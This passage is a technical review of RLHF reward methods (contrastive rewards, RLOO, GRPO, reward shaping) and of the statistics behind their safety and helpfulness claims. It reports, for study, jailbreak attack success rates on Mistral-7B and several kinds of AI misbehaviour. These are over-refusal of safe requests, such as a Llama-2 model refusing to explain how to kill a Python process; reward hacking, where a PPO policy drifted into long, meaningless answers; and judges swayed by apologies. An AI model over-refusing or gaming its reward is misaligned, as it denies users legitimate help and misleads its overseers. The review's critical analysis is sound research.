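| Ordinary | GPT-4 plus human votes (main results) | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 | +23.0 |
| Ordinary | GPT-4 plus human votes (test of k) | 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 | +18.5 |

Every net win rate is positive, and the gains on the two kinds of prompt are similar. GPT-4 alone found about two wins for every loss, but it rated more than two thirds of the pairs as ties.

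The last two rows should be identical, because both give the human-assisted verdict on ordinary prompts for the policy with five baseline responses. One comes from the main results and the other from a test of different values of k. The row from the test is probably right. The figures in the other row, 58, 7 and 35, also appear in the main results for the comparison against DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They are whole percentages, which fits the 100 summary prompts, while the other human-assisted figures for ordinary prompts fit fractions of 102 (48.0% is 49 out of 102, for example). Someone seems to have copied the summary result into the wrong cell. The corrected net win rate is 18.5 points instead of 23.

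The human votes are also weaker evidence of greater helpfulness than the higher win rate suggests. People voted only on pairs that GPT-4 had rated as ties. On ordinary prompts, using the corrected figures, their votes were fairly evenly divided, adding about 27 points to the win rate and 19 to the loss rate. On harmful prompts, they added 11 points to the win rate and 4 to the loss rate, and left most ties unchanged.

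The gains over standard PPO were smaller on the separate safety dataset, from which Shen and colleagues had removed pairs with an unsafe preferred answer. The net win rate there was 7.1 points when GPT-4 judged the responses and 6.1 when humans did. One might expect a method that mainly improved safety to do best on this dataset.

### Two outside reward models that disagree

As a further check, Shen and colleagues had two public reward models, UltraRM-13B and PairRM, pick the better response on 500 HH-RLHF prompts. Both had learned from the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, but they gave very different results:

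| Opponent | UltraRM-13B | PairRM |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 74.8% | 71.8% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 70.5% |
| Standard PPO | 54.4% | 77.2% |

The average UltraRM score was 6.33 for the SFT model, 8.20 for standard PPO and 8.25 for PPO with the contrastive reward, so standard PPO alone achieved about 97% of the total gain.

PairRM's 77.2% is the less credible figure. It is higher than the contrastive policy's win rate against the SFT model, which implies that standard PPO made the SFT model worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, PairRM's figures imply that standard PPO would beat the SFT model only 43% of the time, while UltraRM's imply 71%. GPT-4 and the annotators judged that the contrastive policy beat the SFT model by much more than it beat standard PPO, which supports UltraRM on this point. PairRM's win rates are in the same odd order on the other two datasets. Neither reward model's figures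 separate harmful from ordinary prompts.

### The number of baseline responses

More baseline responses should give a better estimate of what the SFT model usually achieves. The benefit appeared on ordinary prompts but not clearly on harmful ones. All the figures are comparisons with standard PPO:

| k | Net win rate, harmful | Net win rate, ordinary | UltraRM win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15.7 | +2.9 | 49.2% |
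| 3 | +11.7 | +14.7 | 52.4% |
| 5 | +17.7 | +18.5 | 54.4% |

With a single baseline response, the policy was about as helpful as standard PPO, but its average UltraRM score was lower (7.97 against 8.20). The net gain on harmful prompts was almost as large with one baseline response as with five. If a better baseline made the policy safer, harmlessness should also have improved with more baseline responses, although the test was small enough to miss a moderate trend.

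Shen and colleagues also split the prompts by the SFT model's average reward. With the contrastive reward, scores tended to improve more on prompts where the SFT model had scored poorly. They interpret this as better performance on difficult prompts. Any method has more room to improve on such prompts, so the comparison with standard PPO matters more than the size of the improvement.

### Jailbreaks and general ability

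The clearest safety result comes from a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Shen and colleagues attacked several versions of it with RED-EVAL, a set of templates that ask dangerous questions directly, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, or as part of a conversation ("chain of utterances"). The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

| Version | Conversation | Step by step | Direct | Average | MT-Bench |
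|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 97.0% | 20.6% | 24.1% | 47.2% | 6.83 |
| DPO | 46.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 6.68 |
| Standard PPO | 23.9% | 10.5% | 0.5% | 11.6% | 6.88 |
| Contrastive reward | 10.1% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 4.3% | 6.90 |

The average attack success rate fell from 11.6% with standard PPO to 4.3% with the contrastive reward. This rate measures how often the model gave harmful answers, so unlike a win rate, it can't improve just because the model refuses in a friendlier way. The whole improvement was on the two disguised attacks, because the standard PPO model already resisted almost every direct question.

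The average MT-Bench score barely changed, rising from 6.88 to 6.90. One of its two component scores rose from 7.15 to 7.28, and the other fell from 6.61 to 6.53. These scores are evidence against a large loss of general ability, but MT-Bench has few requests that a cautious model might refuse. A model that resisted attacks by refusing anything alarming could get the same results, and Shen and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

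### What subtraction leaves unchanged

Subtracting the same number from the score of every response to a prompt changes neither their order nor the gaps between them. By the result that Rafailov and colleagues proved, it doesn't change the best policy under the KL penalty either. That policy gives each response the probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If b(x) is the baseline, replacing r with r − b multiplies every term for that prompt by exp(−b(x)/β). This factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1.

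Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give two answers that score 3.5 and 2.5, and β = 1. The best policy gives the better answer with odds of e¹ to 1, or 73% of the time. Subtracting a baseline of 3.0 changes the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 but leaves this probability at 73%.

Subtraction can still help PPO find that policy by making its updates less noisy. For example, REINFORCE, the basic reinforcement learning method from which PPO descends, makes each sampled answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward. With the two equally likely answers, sampling the better one moves the policy toward it by half its reward, or 1.75. Sampling the worse one moves the policy away from the better answer by 1.25, because the worse answer also has a positive reward. The average move is (1.75 − 1.25)/2 = 0.25 toward the better answer, but individual updates vary widely. With a baseline of 3.0,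 both samples move the policy 0.25 toward the better answer, so the average stays the same and the updates no longer vary.

PPO already gets much of this benefit from its critic, a second network trained to predict the reward as a response unfolds. PPO updates the policy according to how far the actual reward differs from that prediction. A fixed baseline could still make the critic's task easier. *Reward Centering* (2024) found in other reinforcement learning problems that removing a large constant from the rewards helps the critic, separately from how the critic reduces noise in the policy updates. But Shen and colleagues initialised the critic from the reward model, which predicts raw scores, so training with the contrastive reward first has to undo part of that initialisation.

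In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, a study of a different method, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ran PPO on the helpfulness data and subtracted a reference reward for each prompt, with no other change. Performance was the same as with the raw reward. This is the closest test of subtraction by itself, although their policy was a different model and their reference was not the same kind of average.

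### What rescaling changes

Unlike the subtraction, the factor λ widens the gaps between the rewards of different responses. In the example with two equally likely answers, λ = 2.67 turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2.67, so the best policy gives the better answer 94% of the time instead of 73%. Multiplying the reward by λ changes the optimum in the same way as dividing the KL penalty's weight by λ, so the policy can move further from the SFT model. Shen and colleagues set that weight to 0.05, which would act like 0.019 with λ = 2.67.

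The argument for introducing λ is also doubtful. Subtracting a baseline reduces the average reward but doesn't change the average policy update, as in the REINFORCE example, so there is no lower learning rate for λ to correct. Multiplying by λ raises the average update in that example from 0.25 to 0.67.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggests why this could speed up training. It proves that if a policy's responses to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward, after the KL penalty, the policy receives almost no training signal from that prompt. Multiplying by λ spreads the rewards out, which subtracting a constant doesn't do. This could matter for HH-RLHF because reward models trained on both of its parts tend to separate responses by narrow margins.

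λ also has some undesirable properties. At the start of training, the policy is the SFT model, so the average contrastive reward is close to zero and λ is very large or unstable. In the two-prompt example, the SFT model's average reward is 1.25. The formula gives:

| Average improvement over the SFT model | Raw mean | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 13.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 2.0 | 3.25 | 1.63 |

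The KL penalty would be very weak at first and grow stronger as the policy improved. A running mean softens this change but does not remove it.

The value of λ also depends on the zero point of the reward model's scores, which is arbitrary. The ranking loss determines only differences between scores, so a reward model with 10 added to every score would be just as good. In the two-prompt example, that would raise λ from 2.67 to 16. Subtracting 3 from every score would give λ = −1.33, and PPO would then reward the *worse* responses. Shen and colleagues do not mention a safeguard against this. λ evidently did not go negative in their runs, or the results would have been terrible, but the effective strength of their KL penalty still depended on the arbitrary zero point.

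None of their experiments isolates the effect of λ. They varied the number of baseline responses, but did not run the contrastive reward without λ, or standard PPO with an equally weakened KL penalty. They also did not report how far each policy moved from the SFT model, or whether the standard PPO baseline kept the division by the standard deviation that they had found harmful. The gains over standard PPO could therefore come from a better reward scale. If so, a developer could get the same gains by tuning the KL penalty, without sampling baseline responses.

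### An error in the theorem

Shen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the contrastive reward should make training more robust. It treats the reward as either 0 or 1 and supposes that the reward model sometimes gets it wrong. Let r* be the true reward of the new response, r the reward model's verdict and r_b its verdict on a single baseline response. The error rates are

- c₀, the chance that r = 1 when r* = 0;
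- c₁, the chance that r = 0 when r* = 1.

The theorem assumes that r and r_b are independent once r* is known. It then states that

E[r − r_b] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(r ≠ r_b) · (2P(r* = 1) − 1)

Shen and colleagues interpret the first factor as penalizing prompts where the reward model is unreliable, the second as encouraging responses that differ from the baseline, and the third as giving less weight to difficult prompts.

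The formula is false as stated. Let both error rates be 0.1 and let P(r* = 1) be 0.8. The reward model gives the new response a 1 with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Now draw the baseline reward independently from the same distribution, as happens at the start of training, when the policy is still the SFT model. It also has an average of 0.74, so the expected difference is 0. The two rewards differ with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.385, and the formula gives

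0.8 × 0.385 × 0.6 ≈ 0.18

The example satisfies the theorem's assumption because a baseline reward that is independent of everything else is also independent of r once r* is known.

The error is in how the proof treats agreement between the two verdicts. It splits P(r_b = 1 | r* = 1) into cases where r_b = r and cases where r_b ≠ r. For the first, it makes the substitution

P(r_b = 1 | r* = 1, r_b = r) = P(r = 1 | r* = 1) = 1 − c₁

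But agreement between r and r_b is evidence about r. When the true reward is 1, the verdicts are both 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666 and both 0 with probability 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026. Given that they agree, the chance that both are 1 is 0.666/0.692 ≈ 0.96, not 0.9. The substitution requires r to be independent of *whether the two agree*, which does not follow from r and r_b being independent of each other.

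The proof also assumes that agreement is equally likely whatever the true reward is, but in the example the verdicts agree 69% of the time when r* = 1 and 31% when r* = 0. The proof mistakenly swaps c₀ and c₁ in the cases of disagreement, which makes no difference here because c₀ and c₁ are equal.

A correct version is simple. If the reward model has the same error rates on new and baseline responses, then

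E[r − r_b] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · (P(new response is good) − P(baseline response is good))

The first factor remains after subtraction, so an unreliable reward model does give a weaker signal, but the same is true of the raw reward. Its average is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(new response is good), so the same factor shrinks the gap between good and bad responses. Subtraction removes the constant c₀ but does nothing else to correct for prompts on which the reward model is unreliable.

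The difficulty factor disappears, which also removes a contradiction between the theorem and the experiments. According to the theorem, the contrastive reward makes PPO focus less on difficult prompts. But in their experiments, Shen and colleagues found the largest improvements on those prompts and presented this as another advantage. The finding may well be right, but the theorem can't explain it.

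### Baselines from the current policy

Comparing each response with others to the same prompt has since become common, but other methods usually sample the comparison responses from the current policy instead of the SFT model. The SFT model's average becomes a worse baseline as the policy improves. If the two answers about the stain later score 5.5 and 4.5, subtracting a baseline of 3.0 still removes some of the noise, but subtracting 5.0 would remove all of it. Shen and colleagues suggested running a second round that uses the trained policy to generate new baseline responses.

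*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) instead updates the baseline at every step. It applies REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019, to RLHF. RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the mean reward of the others from each response's reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that because this baseline is independent of the response's own reward, subtracting it doesn't change the average update.

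*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Neither method needs a critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes using GRPO to train a large general model, the critic is typically as big as the policy, so dropping it saves a lot of memory.

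For four responses with rewards of 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and an SFT average of 1.5, the three methods give:

| Raw reward | Contrastive reward, before λ | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.00 | −1.60 |

The responses rank in the same order in every column. The contrastive reward still rates the third response as good because it beats the SFT model, while RLOO and GRPO rate it as average for the current policy.

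GRPO changes more than the baseline, because it also divides by the standard deviation after subtracting the group mean. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that with groups of two, GRPO reduces to pairwise comparison. The better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differ by 5 points or 0.01, so a tiny and possibly meaningless difference counts as much as the difference between a refusal and a dangerous answer. Many implementations leave out the division. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses REINFORCE and subtracts only the group mean.

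Ahmadian and colleagues compared several baselines on HH-RLHF. Their win rates are against the dataset's chosen responses, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Method | What it compares the reward with | Llama 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic's prediction | 32.0% | 29.2% |
| REINFORCE | Average of all past rewards | 55.3% | 37.9% |
| RLOO, 2 responses | The other response | 62.2% | 47.6% |
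| RLOO, 4 responses | Mean of the other three | 64.1% | 43.7% |

Replacing a single overall average with a baseline for each prompt raised the win rate by 7 to 10 points, even with only two responses per prompt. This supports the idea behind the contrastive reward, although RLOO also learns from more responses per prompt than REINFORCE. The comparison with PPO is much weaker evidence. The Llama policy trained with PPO averaged only 16.5 tokens per reply, compared with about 60 for RLOO, so something probably went wrong in its training. The results also combine helpfulness and harmlessness.

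Subtracting a baseline for each prompt does not prevent over-refusal. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) used GRPO to make an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model safer, and the model then refused 25.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest. It still made safety errors 16.1% of the time. A modified method treats safety and usefulness separately and recovers the training signal that GRPO loses when all responses in a group earn the same reward. This method reduced over-refusal to 0.4% and safety errors to 6.3%, while accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 63.3% to 67.9%. Three general fixes for the lost signal did not reduce safety errors on their own, so the reward for each goal seems to matter more than how finely the method compares responses.

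### Bending the centred reward

Subtraction does change the optimum if a curved function follows it. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of the logistic function σ:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of a reference response that counts as good enough. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use σ without the logarithm and average the result over several responses from the SFT model. They call this Preference as Reward (PAR), because under the Bradley–Terry model σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer the new response to the reference.

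| r − r_ref | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| −1 | −1.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

Both functions level off when a response is much better than the reference, so the policy gains little by raising an already high score. Errors in the reward model do the most damage at very high scores. A λ greater than 1 has the opposite effect, because it magnifies high scores along with the rest. The position of the reference now matters too, because it determines where the curve flattens.

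The functions differ for bad responses. Raising a response from −4 to −1 increases the reward by about 2.7 with the log-sigmoid but only 0.25 with the sigmoid. The log-sigmoid therefore gives a stronger incentive to improve the worst responses, which seems preferable for harmlessness.

Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on UltraFeedback and compared several ways of limiting the reward. The win rates below are against the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, with an adjustment for answer length:

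| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| PPO with the raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

PPO with the raw reward had collapsed, with its reward still rising as its answers became long and partly meaningless. PAR's lead over it mostly shows that PAR prevented this collapse, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR did little to improve the best policy reached at any point in training. Raising the weight on the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. This is a reason for caution about λ, which weakens the same penalty, though the best weight depends on the model and the reward.

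This comparison did not include the plain contrastive reward. PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten, whereas Shen and colleagues found almost no gain in helpfulness with one. The sigmoid without any reference did much worse than either version of PAR, so centring clearly matters in this method.

On HH-RLHF, PAR prevented a similar failure in three of four models. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, was stable without PAR. Two annotators checked 200 pairs from the smallest model's training run and preferred the PAR policy to the SFT model in 70% and 71.5% of cases. But Fu and colleagues used only the helpfulness data from HH-RLHF, so their results don't show how PAR affects harmlessness.

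Wang and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness together in one policy. They trained a separate reward model for each, applied the log-sigmoid to each centred score and added the results. If the two judgements are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in both respects.

This changes which response is best, as an example based on their figures shows. Response A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each goal. Response B has a 99% chance on helpfulness but only 45% on harmlessness. The raw scores, relative to the references, add up to the same total:

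- A: 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39
- B: 4.60 − 0.20 = 4.39

A policy trained on the sum gets the same reward for A and B, because B's extra helpfulness offsets its probable harm. With log-sigmoid rewards, A gets log(0.9 × 0.9) = −0.21 and B gets log(0.99 × 0.45) = −0.81, so A's reward is clearly higher. Subtracting a baseline from the combined raw score would have left A and B tied.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with the best of several weighted sums of the raw rewards. They counted a response as a win only if it scored above the SFT model's median on both goals, according to a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed rewards did better at every strength of the KL penalty. The weighted sum usually fell short on one of the goals, and its results got worse as the policy moved further from the SFT model. In separate runs on a single goal, the log-sigmoid also reduced two habits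 that the raw reward encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Bai and colleagues had complained of much the same advice from their over-cautious policies.

The gain was present even when the policy had barely moved from the SFT model and so had little opportunity to exploit the reward model. Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to requiring responses to be good on both goals. However, they trained the combined policy only on prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, not on the red-teaming prompts. The larger reward model was also trained on the same human labels as the smaller ones used in training. It can reveal errors specific to the smaller models, but it would share any general preference for evasive replies that they had learned from the harmlessness labels.

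## What the win rates can and cannot show

To show that a contrastive method makes an assistant safer without making it less helpful, the results must show a gain on harmful prompts and rule out a meaningful loss on ordinary ones. Taken at face value, the counts for SimCSE do both, and those for the contrastive reward come close. But the usual error calculation accounts only for chance in which prompts were included in the test. It doesn't account for differences between training runs, flaws in the judging, or requests missing from the test, such as safe ones that sound dangerous.

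### Intervals for the net win rate

Score each prompt +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The average score is the net win rate d = w − l, where w and l are the shares of wins and losses. With n prompts, its approximate 95% interval is

d ± 1.96 √((w + l − d²)/n)

On ordinary prompts, SimCSE had 35 wins and 21 losses against standard PPO, with n = 100. So d = 0.14, and the margin of error is

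1.96 √((0.35 + 0.21 − 0.14²)/100) ≈ 0.144

The interval runs from −0.4 to +28.4 points. The table gives the same calculation for every comparison with standard PPO. For the contrastive reward, it uses the corrected figure for ordinary prompts and n = 102, which fits the percentages Shen and colleagues report.

| Method | Harmful prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SwAV | +4 (−3.3 to +11.3) | +9 (−3.7 to +21.7) |
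| SwAV-diff | +6 (−2.2 to +14.2) | +10 (−3.7 to +23.7) |
| SimCSE | +59 (+46.9 to +71.1) | +14 (−0.4 to +28.4) |
| SimCSE-diff | +13 (+2.0 to +24.0) | +9 (−4.6 to +22.6) |
| Contrastive reward, GPT-4 | +11.0 (+0.2 to +21.8) | +9.8 (−0.9 to +20.5) |
| Contrastive reward, GPT-4 plus human votes | +17.7 (+4.8 to +30.6) | +18.5 (+1.8 to +35.2) |

On harmful prompts, the intervals for SwAV and SwAV-diff include zero, so neither has a demonstrated safety gain. The contrastive reward's result with GPT-4 as the judge is borderline, at about 22 wins and 11 losses. An exact test on those 33 decided pairs gives a p-value of 0.08. On the separate safety dataset, where the percentages are consistent with about 300 prompts, the intervals also include zero. They are −0.2 to +14.4 with GPT-4 as the judge and −3.2 to +15.4 with human votes added.

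On ordinary prompts, only the human-assisted result for the contrastive reward has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This test does not prove that any of the four contrastive losses improves helpfulness.

### Ruling out a loss

Helpfulness may not have fallen, but an unproven gain doesn't establish that. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that an interval containing zero is not evidence that two methods are alike. A very small test would produce such an interval for almost any two methods.

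Non-inferiority testing addresses this by setting a margin, the largest acceptable drop in performance. A new method is non-inferior if its whole 95% interval lies above minus that margin. With a margin of 5 points, all four contrastive losses pass on ordinary prompts, since their lowest limit is −4.6. With a margin of 3 points, SwAV, SwAV-diff and SimCSE-diff fail, while SimCSE and the contrastive reward still pass.

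The verdict for three of the four variants therefore depends on the margin, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues set one. Margins in other studies vary. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows a loss of 3 points in the share of programming tasks solved. Three clinical trials listed in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) used margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 points. These margins apply to pass rates and medical outcomes, not net win rates, so they are better precedents for setting a margin than for choosing its size.

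*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) offers a less arbitrary rule, under which a new method may lose at most half of the gain an established method achieved. Here, the contrastive method would have to keep at least half of standard PPO's improvement in helpfulness over the SFT model. Applying this rule requires a direct comparison between the standard PPO and SFT models, which neither group reports.

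Ties complicate non-inferiority tests because they narrow the confidence interval. A judge that called every pair a tie would produce a net win rate of exactly zero with no margin of error, and any method would pass. Passing is therefore convincing only if the judge could have detected a loss. On Chen and colleagues' ordinary prompts, GPT-4 preferred all four policies to the SFT model by 24 to 35 points, which is some evidence that it could detect a large difference in helpfulness, though perhaps not a small one.

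### One training run per method

All these intervals treat the trained policies as fixed, so they reflect only how much the win rate could change if the same two policies answered a new sample of prompts. A developer wants to know what would happen after training again with the same method, which also depends on the random seed. The seed controls things like the order of the training data and the random choices made during reinforcement learning.

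Recent experiments suggest that results can vary widely between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of a fine-tuning run produced about twice as much variation as the usual sampling error. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs with the same reward, in which one measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have suggested either a positive or a negative effect.

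Safety scores can vary in the same way. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness.

If training noise in Chen and colleagues' comparisons were also twice the sampling error, the margins of error would grow by a factor of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2. SimCSE's interval would become roughly +32 to +86 on harmful prompts and −18 to +46 on ordinary prompts. The comparisons would still show a safety gain, but they would no longer provide evidence against a loss of helpfulness. The actual amount of training noise in these experiments is unknown.

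Reward model scores also vary between random seeds. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a spread across five seeds of about 1.1 points in a reward model's average benchmark score and 7.2 points in one category. SimCSE improved accuracy on HH-RLHF by 0.89 points, which is smaller than either spread.

Chen and colleagues found that all four contrastive losses beat standard PPO on ordinary prompts, but they compared all four with the same PPO policy. If that policy came from an unlucky run, every variant would look better than it should. The four results are therefore closer to one result for four versions of the method than to four independent confirmations.

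Singling out SimCSE because it did best on harmful prompts adds a further bias, since the best of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. A simple correction for four comparisons replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.50. SimCSE's lower limit on harmful prompts is then still +43.6, but SimCSE-diff's falls from +2.0 to −1.0. SimCSE's is therefore the only one of the four safety gains whose lower limit stays above zero, and that gain fits poorly with the comparisons against the SFT model.

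### What GPT-4 and the annotators had to judge

A precise estimate is useful only if the judge measured the right thing. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt for both test sets, asking GPT-4 to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions better and is more helpful and more harmless. According to the prompt, a harmless response should "prioritize empathy and respect, avoiding any offensive or inflammatory language".

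That definition covers tone but not whether a response gives someone the means to do harm, so a polite plan for a bank robbery would satisfy it. GPT-4 would probably have marked such a plan down anyway, though the prompt contained no instruction to do so. A warm refusal also fits the definition better than a curt one, so friendlier refusals could account for many of SimCSE's 66 wins on harmful prompts.

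Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones. Two members of their team compared 200 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written which, or how GPT-4 had voted. They agreed with each other 93% of the time and with GPT-4 91% of the time. Like GPT-4, though, they had to pick the response that was better, more useful and harmless, so their agreement is little evidence about harmlessness alone. High agreement is also easy to reach when ties are common. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 called 86% of the SwAV comparisons ties, so a person who always answered "tie" would have agreed with it 86% of the time there.

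Shen and colleagues wrote separate prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, which is an improvement. But they still began the harmlessness prompt by telling GPT-4 to choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions better and gives more tailored responses. When the user asks for help with a crime, that criterion favours the assistant that complies. They then asked for safety, fairness and attention to risks, so GPT-4 had to reconcile two conflicting criteria.

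GPT-4 was also told to declare a tie if both responses were unsafe. Ties on harmful prompts include pairs where both responses were fine, pairs where both were dangerous, and pairs where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order changed. About 68% of the comparisons with standard PPO were ties. The net win rate of +11 would be the same whether both policies had refused in all of those cases or both had given harmful advice. The jailbreak results for the Mistral model are more informative here because they count harmful answers directly.

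The human annotators, who voted on the tied cases, had one set of instructions for all of HH-RLHF. Under these instructions, truthfulness and harmlessness took priority over helpfulness, and the model should refuse any question that tries to elicit a harmful answer, preferably with an explanation. These rules are sensible for requests that really are harmful, but they don't warn against refusing safe ones. An annotator who found a question alarming therefore had good reason to vote for the more cautious reply.

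### How reliable are model judges?

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges, including the version of GPT-4 that Chen and colleagues used. The study took 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 safety-related prompts, with votes from three human annotators on each pair, and checked whether changing superficial features of the responses changed the judges' verdicts.

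Apologies had the largest effect on this version of GPT-4. The researchers paired each response with a copy that began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, followed by the original text. The two were equally safe because the copy kept any harmful content, but GPT-4 preferred the copy by a net 97 points. In a more realistic test with responses from two different models, adding the apology to all of one model's responses raised its win rate by 15 points.

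That shift is larger than the net gains on harmful prompts for SwAV, SwAV-diff, SimCSE-diff and the contrastive reward as judged by GPT-4. It is much smaller than SimCSE's 59 points, but the 97-point result shows that the bias can be far stronger when two responses are otherwise alike, as two refusals often are. Its effect on SimCSE's result depends on whether the SimCSE policy apologised more often than standard PPO. In the harmful-prompt example that Chen and colleagues published, both policies' responses begin with "I'm sorry", so that example shows no difference. Counting apologies in the stored responses would show whether there was one overall.

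The same judge changed 5.7% of its votes when the researchers reran it on identical inputs, but the changes nearly cancelled out and moved win rates by only about half a point. Agreement with the human majority ranged from 62% to 71% across the judges, far below the 91% in Chen and colleagues' check. These pairs may have been harder to judge, since they came from many models and covered subjects such as self-harm, on which every judge did badly.

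Other results are more favourable to model judges. In *AfriGuard* (2026), human reviewers agreed with more than 87% of a model's safety labels. But the model was labelling single responses, which is easier than choosing the safer of two. Reviewers may also be inclined to accept a label when they only have to accept or reject it.

Length bias, the most familiar complaint about model judges, looks less serious when they judge safety. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened responses without changing their meaning, this version of GPT-4 tended to prefer the shorter original in near-identical pairs, and win rates between models changed by only 1 point. Longer answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain on harmful prompts.

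Length could still affect the helpfulness win rates, because a longer answer usually contains more content. All four contrastive policies wrote longer answers than standard PPO on Arena-Hard, but the policy with the longest answers did not score best. SwAV-diff's answers were about 30 tokens shorter than SwAV's and won slightly more often. Length may account for part of the gain that all four policies shared, but it doesn't explain the differences between them.

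### Safe requests that sound dangerous

Even with perfect judges and many training runs, the two sets of prompts would not measure over-refusal well. Harmful prompts test whether a policy refuses when it should, and ordinary prompts test whether it still answers questions about cooking or history. Over-refusal mostly affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses.

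A test on ordinary prompts can easily miss an increase in refusals of safe requests. Suppose that 1% of ordinary requests sound dangerous but are safe, and that a new method raises the refusal rate on them from 10% to 30%. If each extra refusal means one fewer win, the net win rate falls by only 0.2 points, even though the people who make those requests would find the assistant much worse. A test with 100 prompts would contain about one such request.

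Nor does a harmlessness score show how often a model over-refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open models. They used XSTest and OR-Bench, a larger set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with a matching set of toxic prompts. Across the models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers was −0.03, which is practically zero. Some of the OR-Bench results show how widely models differ:

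| Model | Refuses safe prompts | Gives harmful answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata-7B did badly on both, so a model can be safe without refusing every request that sounds alarming. But the models come from different developers who used different data, so the lack of a correlation across them doesn't show that a single model could be made more cautious without changing its over-refusal.

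The Llama-2-7B row is the most relevant to the contrastive experiments because Chen and colleagues trained policies of the same family and size. Meta's safety-trained version never gave a harmful answer in this test, but it refused one safe prompt in ten. For example, it refused to explain how to kill a Python process, saying it could not help harm any living being, "including a Python process".

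Al Hasan and Biswas report that the same model refused 9.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a figure that is probably too low. Only 250 of the 450 XSTest prompts are safe, but all their XSTest rates are multiples of 1/450, so the 9.8% looks like 44 refusals divided by all 450 prompts. Dividing by the 250 safe prompts gives 17.6%.

Over-refusal is also easier to score than harm. The study used two language models from different families as judges, and their estimates of over-refusal across models had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was only 0.36 for harmful answers, mainly because the judges disagreed about answers that gave partial help or began with a warning. The contrastive experiments did not measure over-refusal, even though it is the more reliable of the two measurements.

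A human check of the two judges is less convincing because its reported figures can't both be right. One of the researchers reviewed 50 cases in which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly sided with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. The researcher could agree with at most one judge in each case, so the two counts should add up to no more than 50.

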